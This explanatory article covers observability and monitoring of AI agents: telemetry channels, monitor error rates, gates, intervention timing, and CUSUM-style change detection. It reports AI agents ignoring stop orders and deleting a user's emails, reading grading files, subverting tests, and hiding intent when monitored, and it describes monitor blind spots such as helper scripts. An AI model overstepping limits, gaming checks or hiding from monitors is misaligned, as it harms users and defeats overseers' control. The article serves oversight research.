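# Observability of AI systems for oversight: when monitoring can act in time, and what the absence of an alarm shows

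## What it means to observe an AI system

Observability is the degree to which somebody outside a system can work out its state from records of its behaviour. The term comes from control engineering. Software engineers borrowed it for large computer programs, and researchers now apply it to AI systems, especially agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other programs. Overseers of an AI system need to know the parts of its state that matter for safety, such as whether an agent is still doing the task its user set, or is about to destroy something nobody asked it to touch.

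*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity with the goal of sufficiently reducing the risks of using an AI system. It divides oversight into monitoring and intervening, so oversight includes more than observation. A monitor is a person, program or model that reads records of an AI system and raises an alert when it judges something wrong. It depends on a signal, which is a recorded difference between a system that is causing or preparing harm and one that is not. If both systems would leave the same records, there is no signal, and even a better monitor could not use those records to tell them apart.

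Suppose a company gives a coding agent access to its code repository and its production database, the live database that holds customers' orders. The company sets up a counter that tallies destructive operations, such as deleted rows and dropped tables, and alerts an engineer when the tally passes a limit. Once an hour, a second language model reads the transcript of the agent's session, which contains the agent's messages, its commands and the replies to them. A program at the database, called a gate, holds every statement from the agent until the statement passes a check.

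### Kalman's definition and the looser one

Rudolf Kalman's *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960) gave observability an exact definition. Kalman defined the state of a system as the smallest set of numbers one must specify now to predict how the system will behave later. The outputs are the quantities one can measure directly. His examples for a car are speed, measured by speedometer, and position, measured by eye. A quantity that depends on the state is observable if measurements of the outputs over some finite period determine its exact value. The system is completely observable if every such quantity is observable.

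Take a car that rolls along a straight road at constant speed. Its state consists of two numbers, position $p$ and speed $v$, and over each interval of $T$ seconds between measurements they change as follows:

$$p_{k+1} = p_k + T v_k, \qquad v_{k+1} = v_k$$

If a car is moving at constant speed, two readings of its position are enough to work out that speed. A car that is at 100 metres and then at 120 metres one second later is travelling at 20 metres per second. If the only instrument is a speedometer, it will always read 20, wherever the car started, so its readings can be used to calculate the distance travelled but not the car's position.

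Kalman's general test, stated here in an equivalent form, gives the same result by algebra. The output is a row vector $b$ times the state, and a matrix $\Phi$ takes the state from one measurement to the next. A system with $n$ state variables is completely observable exactly when the rows $b, b\Phi, \dots, b\Phi^{n-1}$ are linearly independent. For the position instrument, the rows are $(1,0)$ and $(1,T)$, which are independent. For the speedometer, both rows are $(0,1)$, so they are dependent and the system is not completely observable.

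Neither a more accurate speedometer nor more time spent watching it would solve the problem. Gilbert (1963), working on the same theory, stated the general point that an unobservable system has modes of behaviour that nobody can determine from the available outputs. AI systems can have such blind spots too, and *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) includes limits on what monitors can observe in its mathematical model of guardrails for agents. The observer can work out the speed from the position readings of 100 and 120 only because they already know the law of motion.

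Kalman (1963) showed in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* that the relation between a linear system's inputs and outputs determines only the part of the system that is both completely observable and completely controllable. He also showed that two linear systems whose equations change over time can respond identically to every test pulse even though one is stable and the other is not.

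Nobody has equations of this kind for a language model working in a company's files, so nobody can run Kalman's test on a coding agent. When people talk about the observability of AI, they mean something closer to what software engineers mean by the word, which is how well a program's operators can tell from its telemetry what is happening inside it. Telemetry usually comes in three forms. Metrics are numbers over time, such as requests per second. Logs are time-stamped entries about single events, and traces record the path of one request through the programs that handle it. *AgentTrace* (2026), a logging framework for agents, adapts this approach with a schema of cognitive, operational and contextual traces.

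Observability in this sense is a matter of degree and no theorem supports it, but Kalman's question is still the right one to ask of any set of records. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, explains in plain language that a system is observable if every distinct initial state produces a distinguishable output trajectory. Overseers only need the dangerous states to leave different records from the harmless ones.

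### Observing, understanding, controlling

Suppose the database's log accurately records the deletion of 4,000 rows at 14:05. The entry would be the same whether the deletion was a clean-up ordered by a manager or the loss of 4,000 live orders. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a review of 63 public artifacts on agent systems (research papers, benchmarks, engineering notes), found monitoring or traces clearly present in 37 of them. According to the review, knowing that an agent called a program's interface does not show who authorised the call, whether a checkpoint came before it, or whether anyone independently checked the result.

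Gaube and colleagues break the same difficulty into conditions: the relevant cues must be available to overseers in time, and overseers must notice them and interpret them correctly. Good records ensure only that the cues are available. An engineer who has a flawless log but doesn't know what the agent's task was will learn very little from the 14:05 entry.

Being able to observe a system is different from being able to control it. Kalman called a state controllable if some input can bring the system from it to a chosen rest state in finite time. He proved that controllability and observability mirror each other mathematically, but a system can have one without the other. An engineer who receives the counter's alert at night but has no permission to revoke the agent's credentials can observe the deletions but can't control them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*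 (2025), a research agenda, uses "control" in the engineers' sense of managing a system's behaviour to achieve a desired outcome, often in a feedback loop, and includes both monitoring and intervention under it.

### What overseers can record

The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists a system's inputs, its outputs and the model itself as places to monitor. There are more places to monitor when an agent acts on other people's systems.

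| Channel | What it can reveal | When it becomes available | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs (answers, finished code) | Whether the result is wrong or harmful in itself | When the agent delivers it | The user and the model's provider |
| Attempted actions (commands, tool calls) | What the agent tried to do, including attempts that failed | Before the action runs | Whoever runs the software around the model |
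| Effects of actions | What changed in files, databases and outside systems | After the action, sometimes long after | The owner of the affected system |
| Chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts) | Plans and reasons | While the model writes it, often before it acts | The provider, and the customer only if the provider passes it on |
| Internal activations (the numbers a model computes on the way to its text) | Processing that may never appear in the text | During the computation | Whoever runs the model itself |
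| Infrastructure logs | Programs started, files opened, hosts contacted | Moments after each event, if someone collects them | The operator of the machine, network or cloud account |
| Reports from outsiders | Harm that the company's own records do not contain | Hours to months later | The outsider, until he or she reports it |

An agent's own record of its session is the easiest to collect, but it covers less than it seems to. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentSpy* that the smallest unit in such a record is a single action. When an agent runs a helper script that reads secret keys and uploads them, the record contains one command and none of the files or hosts involved. The hourly reader in the example would miss the upload. To capture this activity, they run the agent inside an isolated virtual machine and record, from outside the agent, the network traffic and system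 calls (requests that programs make to the operating system) of the agent and every process it starts.

In one study, three language models each attempted 77 tasks three times. Among the tasks on which all three runs passed the tests of the result, the agent did things unrelated to the task in 18% of cases, read the grading files in 7%, and ignored the developers' guidance in 17%. An overseer who saw only the outputs would have had no reason to investigate any of these cases. System-level records are also incomplete. If an agent deletes rows in a remote database, these records show only traffic to a host that the agent has good reason to contact, and counting the lost rows requires the database's own log.

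Monitoring the chain of thought is attractive because overseers can sometimes read a model's plan there before the model carries out any of it. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that monitoring this text detected models subverting tests in coding tasks or deceiving users. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes such monitoring as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. These are a developer's findings about the models it knows best, but OpenAI also reported that penalising "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and made the models hide their intent.

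A record may also exist but be unavailable to the people who need it. Bühler and colleagues note that some providers return a model's reasoning in encrypted form, so the customer can see its actions but can't read its reasoning. A company that rents a model over the internet generally has no access to its activations either. Privacy can also limit what operators see. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform on which agents run scientific workflows, always collects metrics such as token counts and the duration of tool calls, but collects traces with prompt text and tool arguments only from users who have opted in. For other users, the operators can see how much activity there was but not its content.

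Research set-ups can keep nearly everything. The auditing tool in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) logs the complete context before each model call, every tool call and every change to a file in the workspace, so researchers can look up what information the agent had instead of guessing from the final output. It also logs both the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reports, because the same name may not always lead to the same model.

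### Two ways for a monitor to be wrong

A monitor can stay silent about a real problem, and it can raise an alert about a harmless case. Sensitivity is the share of real problems on which it raises an alert. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases on which it raises one. Suppose that the transcript reader goes through 1,000 transcripts, with these invented counts:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
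|---|---|---|---|
| Real problem | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |

Its sensitivity is 16/20, or 80%, and its false-alarm rate is 49/980, or 5%. Even so, 49 of the 65 alerts are false, because harmless transcripts far outnumber harmful ones, and an engineer has to look into each alert. Sensitivity alone is close to meaningless, since a monitor that raises an alert on every transcript scores 100%.

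Measurements of a monitor often give only its sensitivity, the share of real problems it reports. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. In each session, Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. This is a planted test case, a known problem inserted on purpose to see whether a monitor reports it. The testers refused the command in 143 sessions, a sensitivity of 13.6%, while an automated classifier blocked the same commands in 937, or 89%. The testers' sensitivity also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so 110 would have got past both.

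Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on code they cared about, which may have made them careless. The post gives no false-alarm rate for the classifier alongside the 89%, which also comes from a single collection of commands. On attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built to find the classifier's weaknesses, the classifier missed 12% before Anthropic hardened it and 7% afterwards. Bühler and colleagues do report both detections and false alarms for their own security rules. The rules detected four of five categories of attack and raised no false alarms in 50 runs, but 50 runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of a few percent.

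### Before, during and after the action

A pre-execution gate is a check that an action must pass before it runs. In Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a classifier reviews each tool call before it runs for problems such as mass file deletion or leaks of sensitive data, then allows safe calls and blocks risky ones. A gate has to decide before the action has had any effect, and the same command can be harmless or destructive depending on the situation. Anthropic therefore now gives the classifier the current state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work.

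Live monitoring means reading records while the agent is still working and alerting someone who can step in. How well this works depends partly on the rule being monitored. Bühler and colleagues separate prohibitions from obligations. A single system call can show that an agent has broken a rule against reading a private key, so a monitor can report the violation at once. But if the agent is supposed to follow the developers' guidance, nobody knows that it has failed to do so until the run ends.

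A later audit works from the finished record. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which proposes tamper-evident logs for agents, argues that the unit of harm is a sequence of steps, not a single action: what the agent retrieved, which policy the software checked, which person it consulted, where the command ran. An audit can reconstruct that sequence. It can't reverse the harm, but it can lead to changes that prevent further harm. Gaube and colleagues count this slower work, on data from days or weeks, as oversight in its own right.

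Some systems combine auditing and live monitoring. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews interactions within 30 minutes of their completion, IT Brief UK reported. This is an audit of the completed interaction, but if the agent has moved on to its next task, it is also live monitoring of that agent with a lag. OpenAI hopes that shortening the lag will eventually allow it to check actions before agents take them.

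At the company with the coding agent, the gate can stop the 14:05 deletion before any rows are lost, but it covers only the database and would miss a deletion in the repository. The counter rises once rows have started to disappear, perhaps early enough to save the rest. If the transcript reader starts each review on the hour, it reaches the deletion at 15:00, and whether the 55-minute delay matters depends on what the company can still restore by then.

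## When a warning can still change the outcome

The 55-minute delay between the deletion and the hourly review could cause the company to lose a day's orders, or it could make no difference.

1. To prevent a harm, somebody has to change the course of events before the point of no return, which is the moment after which nobody can prevent that particular harm.
2. An overseer who relies on monitoring changes the course of events only in response to a signal. Until a signal arrives, they let the system carry on.
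3. Reading a signal, judging what it means and acting on it all take time.
4. The overseer's action achieves nothing unless they have the power to make it take effect.

Monitoring prevents a harm only if the signal comes early enough for someone with the power to intervene to read it, judge it and act on it while the harm can still be prevented. Otherwise, the monitor may still produce an accurate account of how the harm happened.

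The first premise is true by definition. The second describes only one way of working, since a company can also take precautions that need no signal. Monitoring that looks good on paper tends to fail on the other two, which are about people and machinery. The conclusion is only a necessary condition, because an engineer who gets the alert in time can still misread it, or restart the agent in a way that resumes the deletion.

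### The timeline

The argument becomes easier to apply once the moments are laid out in order:

```
start of                          intervention      point of
problem            alert          takes effect      no return
   |-----------------|-----------------|-----------------|
     detection delay    reaction time     time to spare
   |<--------------- intervention window --------------->|
```

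Detection delay $D$ is the time from the start of the problem to the alert. Reaction time $R$ is the time from the alert to the moment an intervention takes effect, so it includes the minutes an engineer spends finding a laptop. The intervention window $W$ is the time from the start of the problem to the point of no return. Monitoring can prevent the harm only if

$$D + R < W$$

People may disagree about when a problem started, but this doesn't affect whether the inequality holds, because $D$ and $W$ both run from the same moment. They might choose the moment the agent deleted the first row, or three minutes earlier, when it wrote that the orders table looked like test data. Choosing the earlier moment adds three minutes to each side. Either way, the intervention has to take effect before the point of no return. Splitting the time up is useful because $D$ depends mostly on the monitor, $R$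 on the people and tools behind it, and $W$ on the harm, so a company can estimate each of them before anything goes wrong.

Suppose the coding agent starts deleting live orders at 14:05 and removes 400 a minute, so that all 4,000 will be gone at 14:15. The counter alerts the engineer at 14:06, when deletions reach its limit of 400. The engineer needs six minutes to open the alert, find out that nobody ordered a clean-up and revoke the agent's credentials, so the deletions stop at 14:12, with 2,800 orders gone and 1,200 left. The system doesn't overwrite the backup until 16:00, so the engineer can still use it to restore the missing orders. This takes ten more minutes and finishes at 14:22, before the warehouse collects the day's orders at 14:30.

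| Harm | Window | Counter: $D + R$ | Hourly transcript reader: $D + R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first orders vanish from the live database (14:05) | 0 min | 7 min, too late | 61 min, too late |
| The last 1,000 orders start to vanish (14:12:30) | 7.5 min | 7 min, in time | 61 min, too late |
| Missing orders miss the day's shipment (14:30) | 25 min | 17 min, in time | 71 min, too late |
| Missing orders are gone for good (16:00) | 115 min | 17 min, in time | 71 min, in time |

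The transcript reader is therefore too slow to help with the shipment but fast enough to keep the orders from being lost permanently. Whether a monitor is fast enough depends on which harm it is meant to prevent. The margin matters too, because the counter saves the last 1,000 orders with only 30 seconds to spare, and an engineer who stops to read one more log loses some of them. Real delays also vary, which makes it harder to calculate how fast a monitor must be.

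If the agent had deleted all 4,000 rows with a single statement, there would have been almost no time to stop the deletion, and the counter could only have helped the restoration start sooner. With the gate, the orders stay in the live database during the check, so a slow check delays the agent but doesn't affect the customers. But this helps only if the gate flags the statement as dangerous.

Most of the counter's seven-minute delay is the time the engineer takes to act. The company could remove that time by letting the counter revoke the credentials itself, which would stop the agent within seconds of 14:06 and save nearly 3,600 orders. However, the counter would then also stop every legitimate clean-up of more than 400 rows partway through.

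### Cues that are hidden, late or scattered

The example so far assumes that an alert's meaning is clear to the person who receives it. Gaube and colleagues treat human monitoring as a signal detection task, an idea from the psychology of perception. An overseer searches the system's records for cues, or evidence that something is wrong, and accumulates them until they justify intervening. Harmless activity also produces suspicious cues, so the overseer needs a threshold for intervening. Lowering it catches more real problems but also interrupts more harmless work.

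The alert threshold affects timing as well as accuracy. An overseer who wants to be surer will usually have to wait longer, because evidence takes time to accumulate. If the counter's limit were 100 deletions instead of 400, the alert would come at 14:05:15 and the same six-minute reaction would save 300 more orders. The lower limit would also alert the engineer to every small clean-up. An engineer who has learned that about three alerts in four are false, as in the invented count of 1,000 transcripts, has good reason to check carefully before stopping an agent mid-task, and that checking adds to the reaction time.

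Gaube and colleagues note that the cues an overseer relies on can be hidden, delayed or fragmented across systems. At the company, a deletion inside a helper script is hidden from the transcript reader. If the database sends its log to the counter only every five minutes, the cue is delayed, and the counter can't raise an alert at 14:06 whatever its limit.

Fragmented cues are harder to deal with. The database log shows how many rows were deleted, the company's ticket system shows whether a manager asked for a clean-up, and the transcript shows what task the user gave the agent. None of the three is alarming by itself. The engineer has to combine them to know that the deletion is a mistake, and if they require three different logins, that may take most of the six minutes. Gaube and colleagues add that a cue that appears far from the point of failure may need an explicit mapping to it. For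 example, few engineers would see a sudden drop in the warehouse's workload and think of the coding agent.

Their framework also lists two requirements for intervention, capability and feasibility. Capability covers permission, skill, willingness to take the risk, a correct understanding of the situation, and coordination with anyone who shares the job. When they applied the framework to a hiring example, writing down the roles of the two people formally in charge of oversight revealed a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other. Feasibility covers whether a suitable intervention exists at that moment, and at what cost and effort. An organisation can set a policy for some interventions in advance and leave others to the overseer's judgement at the time. An engineer with a written rule for unexplained deletions doesn't have to decide at 14:08 whether stopping the agent is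 justified.

The framework came out of a 2025 seminar that brought together researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields. They filled in a template based on the framework for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics, and found that it revealed unclear roles and dependencies. This exercise tested whether people can use the template, not whether overseers who use it prevent more harm.

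### An inbox and three orders to stop

A person may have a signal, enough time and the right to intervene, and still lack control. In February 2026 Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", gave an agent access to her email. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to a person's accounts and takes instructions by chat. Yue asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. The program was running on a Mac mini, a small desktop computer, and she was following the conversation on her phone.

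Yue, a Meta AI safety researcher, tried to stop an OpenClaw agent that was deleting her emails. Simon Willison (2026) reproduced her posts on his weblog and described her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. Yue ran to the Mac mini on which the agent was running. She later told the agent that she couldn't get it to stop until she had killed all the processes on the machine, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. The agent replied that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

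Yue could see the agent's commands in the chat, and within a minute of asking what was going on, she correctly judged that it should stop. She also had some time to act. The agent was still working through the inbox when she sent her later messages, so an effective stop at 6:01 would have spared whatever it had not yet reached. She had the authority to stop it, since the agent and the inbox were hers, but she had no working control at hand.

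A likely reason is that OpenClaw did not recognise "STOP OPENCLAW" as an order to stop. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that, before this change to the code, the whole message had to be either "/stop" or exactly one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit, interrupt. A plain "stop" would have triggered the program's own stop function, as readers told Yue, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. This explanation is only probable, because nobody has established which version she was running.

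According to its release notes, OpenClaw version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that end a run (OpenClaw, 2026), and OpenClaw's *FAQ* now lists all three of Yue's orders. The change looks like a response to her case, though the release notes don't mention her. The *FAQ* also explains that by default the program passes any other message sent during a run to the model as guidance for its next step, which works only if the model follows it. To stop programs that the agent has started in the background, the *FAQ* tells users to ask the agent to kill them, so this method also depends on the agent complying.

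The case is more exactly described as a long reaction time than as missing authority. Yue had an effective way to stop the agent, but it was attached to a computer in another place, so her reaction time included the run to reach it. If an overseer has no working control, $R$ is infinite and no monitor is fast enough. If the control is somewhere else, $R$ is the time it takes to get there. If an engineer lacks permission to revoke the agent's credentials, $R$ includes the time it takes to wake somebody who has it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it, and so create an illusion of control.

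This is one incident, known mainly from the account and screenshots of the person it happened to, and the timed messages end at 6:03, so nobody can calculate how much mail a faster stop would have saved. The harm may also have been less permanent than it looked. Email programs usually keep trashed messages for a while, and those messages can be recovered until the program empties the trash.

### Where the argument needs limits

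A warning that comes too late to prevent one harm can still help prevent later ones. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-written report on one patient, from what they call systemic oversight, such as a designer who tracks the system's performance over many patients and eventually retrains it. Retraining doesn't help the patients whose reports were wrong last month, but it does help later patients. Similarly, OpenClaw's longer list of stop phrases came too late to protect Yue's inbox, but it may protect another user's.

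The premise about the point of no return applies to one harm at a time, so a signal that comes too late for one harm may still be early enough to prevent the next. If the company's agent runs the same faulty job every afternoon, the review at 15:00 leaves 23 hours to prevent tomorrow's deletion. The same is true of harms that accumulate. The loss of 4,000 orders is 4,000 separate losses, each with its own point of no return, which is why the counter could still save 1,200 orders after the rest were lost. A late monitor can therefore still be useful, but only for harms that repeat or build up. If the agent publishes a customer's home address, even a perfect explanation the next day doesn't help that customer. And if a company runs fifty copies of the same agent, it may have less than a day before a harm repeats.

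Standing restrictions are a more serious challenge to the premise that the overseer acts only on a signal, because they can prevent a harm that nobody ever detects. If the database account the agent uses has no permission to delete rows, the 14:05 deletion fails whether or not anyone is watching. Nobody needs time to intervene, because the company has removed the action in advance. The premise remains true of an overseer who relies on monitoring, but nobody has to rely on monitoring alone. Gaube and colleagues place human oversight within a larger system of risk management, and describe the oversight that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems as a way to reduce the risks that technical safeguards leave behind. Some precautions fall between standing restrictions and monitoring, such as halting the agent whenever its monitor goes silent. The gate acts before anything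 happens, but it belongs with the monitors because, unlike a missing permission, it has to tell a dangerous statement from a harmless one and can get that wrong.

Yue thought her instruction to do nothing without approval was a standing restriction that would apply before any warning. It had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but she had given it as a chat message. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session's record exceeds that limit, a program such as OpenClaw replaces older material with a shorter summary, a process users call compaction. Yue said that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the instruction was lost as a result. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it said that it did and had violated it. This is weak evidence against her explanation, because her question had just repeated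 the instruction. If she had instead given the agent an account that could read her mail but not move it, compaction would not have removed that limit.

The case therefore contains two separate failures. In the student essay *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) treats Yue's instruction as the oversight mechanism and concludes that it "did nothing". That describes the lost instruction well, but the stop messages failed for a different reason. If the instruction had survived compaction, the stop messages would have been unnecessary, but the problem that made them fail would have remained.

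Restrictions also have a limit. Huang describes how a user can approve 47 steps one after another, each of them permitted, and end up with a result they would never have approved. The company can forbid deletion in the production database, but an agent whose job is to correct customers' orders needs to be able to change them, and it can do a good deal of damage by changing them wrongly. The more useful the agent's permissions are, the more the company has to rely on somebody noticing when it misuses them.

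A monitor may also prevent harm without raising an alert, if the prospect of being caught deters people. An employee who knows that the company reviews every transcript may never ask the agent to copy the customer list. The review can happen an hour or a month later, as long as the employee expects it and expects consequences. Deterrence, like standing restrictions, is an exception to the premise that monitoring works only through a signal that somebody acts on. The inequality doesn't apply to deterrence, because nobody has to intervene.

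It is much less clear how far this applies to the agent as well as the employee. To be deterred, a system has to take the monitor into account and act differently because of what would happen if it were detected. An agent that has lost its instruction in a summary cannot do that. As far as anyone can tell, Yue's agent was carrying out what was left of its task, in full view of its user. With a more calculating system, the threat of detection might prevent the misbehaviour or merely move it somewhere less visible. OpenAI found that penalising "bad thoughts" taught models to hide their intent. That finding concerns training, not deterrence, but it is a reason to take the second possibility seriously. A company that relies on deterrence should at least know whether it expects to deter the employee or the agent.

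## Calculating how fast a monitor must be

The counter at the company can follow a simple rule, because 400 deletions in a minute look nothing like the agent's normal work. But an agent that has misread its task may try destructive commands only somewhat more often than usual. No single command then shows that something is wrong, so the monitor has to collect evidence over several looks. Statisticians have studied this problem since the 1950s under the name quickest-change detection. The goal is to detect a change in a stream of observations as soon as possible without raising too many false alarms.

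### How evidence adds up

Suppose a monitor checks the coding agent once a minute for whether it has just tried a destructive command, and that the agent does so in 10% of minutes when it is working properly and in 40% when it has gone wrong. A minute with a destructive command is then four times as likely if the agent has gone wrong, and a minute without one is two thirds as likely. The natural logarithms of these ratios are the scores for each kind of minute, +1.39 with a destructive command and −0.41 without one. The monitor keeps a running total of the scores, never lets it fall below zero, and raises an alert when the total reaches a threshold.

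E. S. Page introduced this procedure in 1954, and statisticians call it CUSUM, for cumulative sum. If $p_0(x)$ is the probability of an observation $x$ from a healthy system and $p_1(x)$ its probability from a failing one, the total after look $n$ is

$$S_n = \max\left(0,\; S_{n-1} + \ln\frac{p_1(x_n)}{p_0(x_n)}\right)$$

In the run below, the threshold is 4.61 and the agent goes wrong just before the sixth look.

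| Look | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive command? | no | yes | no | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Total | 0 | 1.39 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 1.56 | 1.15 | 2.54 | 3.92 | 3.52 | 4.90 |

The alert comes at look 11. The harmless command at look 2 has almost no effect by then, because the quiet minutes after it pulled the total back down. A tally that only rises would eventually reach its limit through legitimate small deletions. Without the floor at zero, a long healthy session would build up a large negative total, and the monitor would need extra evidence to get back to zero.

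Once the agent has gone wrong, the total rises by 0.31 per look on average, so it takes about 15 looks to reach 4.61. The run in the table was lucky, with destructive commands in four of the last six minutes. The average gain of 0.31 is the information per look, $I$, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The more a failing system's records differ from a healthy one's, the larger $I$ is, and it is zero in a blind spot.

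The threshold determines how often the monitor raises a false alarm. The usual measure is the average number of looks before a healthy system sets off an alert, and the false-alarm level $\alpha$ is one divided by that number. A threshold of $\ln(1/\alpha)$ keeps false alarms at that level or below. The monitor above has a threshold of 4.61, the natural logarithm of 100, so it averages at least 100 looks between false alarms. Raising the threshold to 6.91 increases that minimum to 1,000 but adds about seven looks to the delay. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows the same tradeoff in one simulated run, where the mean shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the shift 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have detected the shift sooner, but it gave a false alarm at observation 112.

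In 1971 Gary Lorden showed that, as false alarms become rarer, Page's procedure approaches the shortest possible worst-case delay, which is roughly $\ln(1/\alpha)/I$ looks. The worst case is a problem that starts at the least convenient moment and after the least helpful history. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Lorden's work, credits him with the first theory of this kind. If a delay of 15 looks is too long for a company, a cleverer way of adding up the same evidence therefore won't help much. The company has to look more often, look at something more informative, or accept more false alarms.

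The basic form of this theory assumes that the looks are independent and that the designer knows both sets of probabilities. Neither assumption is safe for an agent, whose first deletion often leads to a second. Xie and colleagues write that modern data are difficult for the classical methods partly because observations can depend on earlier ones and behaviour can keep changing after the problem starts.

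A gate can't wait for later observations, so it most resembles the older Shewhart chart, which in its basic form judges each observation alone. For a given rate of false alarms, that rule has the best chance of detecting a change at the moment it happens, but it ignores earlier evidence. Because a gate checks each command only once, reducing its false alarms leads to more misses instead of more delay. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an example. A fast first filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by employees. Adding a second stage, which reasons about the flagged actions, reduced this to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, it also raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

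### A race between detection and drift

Whether a monitor that needs 15 readings is fast enough depends on how long those readings take and how quickly the problem grows. Nagaraj and Lee, two economists in the US Federal Reserve System, put both into one model. They describe an agent's risk with two or three numbers that change over time, such as a trading agent's leverage (how much it has borrowed relative to what it owns). While the agent works properly, these numbers fluctuate around a normal level. At some unknown moment, the agent may switch to a violating mode, which adds a steady drift towards a limit set by its operator. The monitors take noisy readings only at fixed intervals.

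In this model, the most important readings are of the agent's attempted actions. If a control keeps blocking the agent's oversized orders, the agent's leverage stays normal, and a monitor that reads only leverage will detect little of the problem. The attempts remain visible however well the control works. They also show a change in the agent's behavior immediately, whereas leverage takes time to build up.

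For a monitor of attempted actions, the expected detection delay is

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \Delta\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{I}\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is the time between looks. The fraction is the number of looks from Lorden's theory. The half is there because a problem starts, on average, midway between two looks. The time the agent takes to drift to the limit is the escape time,

$$T_{\text{esc}} = \frac{g_0}{\nu}$$

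where $g_0$ is the margin between the normal level and the limit, and $\nu$ is the speed of the drift. Monitoring works only if $\mathbb{E}[D] + R < T_{\text{esc}}$. This is the inequality $D + R < W$ with an average in place of the actual delay and the escape time as the intervention window. Nagaraj and Lee give values for two agents:

| Symbol | Meaning | Trading agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
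| $\Delta$ | Time between looks | 0.1 s | 1 s |
| $I$ | Information per look | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| $\alpha$ | False-alarm level | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| $R$ | Reaction time | 0.05 s | 0.5 s |
| $g_0$ | Margin | 2 | 5 |
| $\nu$ | Drift per second | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| $\mathbb{E}[D] + R$ | Expected delay plus reaction | 3.55 s | 47 s |
| $T_{\text{esc}}$ | Escape time | 20 s | 100 s |

For the trading agent, $\ln(1/0.001)$ is 6.91, and dividing it by 0.2 gives about 34.5 looks. Adding half a look and multiplying by 0.1 s gives 3.50 s, and the reaction time of 0.05 s brings the total to 3.55 s. By then the drift has used up less than a fifth of the margin. Only an automatic brake can react that fast. An engineer who needs six minutes would be far too late, however good the monitor was.

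If the monitor looked every 30 s instead, the expected delay would be about 1,050 s, or 17 and a half minutes, against the same escape time of 20 s. The slowest workable interval comes from setting delay plus reaction equal to the escape time and solving for $\Delta$:

$$\Delta_{\max} = \frac{T_{\text{esc}} - R}{\frac{1}{2} + \ln(1/\alpha)/I} = \frac{19.95}{35.04} \approx 0.57 \text{ s}$$

When the limit is 20 seconds away, checking every five seconds is too slow, because it allows only about four checks before the escape and the monitor needs about 35. An interval of 0.57 s is just the break-even point and leaves no safety margin. The drift is noisy, and in the model an intervention that arrives exactly at the escape time is more likely than not to be too late.

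The two formulas also imply that a weaker violation can be harder to stop. If the drift is half as strong, the agent takes twice as long to reach the limit, but the monitor gets only a quarter as much information from each look, because that information depends on the square of the signal. With an eighth of the drift, the trading agent takes 160 s to reach the limit and the monitor takes about 221 s to detect the violation. This holds only while the agent's tendency to return to its normal level is negligible, but slow drift towards a limit is a reasonable concern.

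The model has a separate condition for brief violations. If an agent misbehaves in bursts that end before the monitor has collected enough evidence, each burst can do damage undetected. Normal fluctuations can also push a healthy agent over the limit, and only a wider margin or a steadier agent makes that less likely. Under the model's assumptions, monitoring speed has no effect on sudden, irreversible actions.

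Nagaraj and Lee call the speed requirement a "Nyquist condition", by analogy with signal processing, where reconstructing a signal from samples requires more than two samples per cycle of its fastest component. In both cases, the problem is looking too rarely, but the agent's drift has no cycles and their condition has no factor of two.

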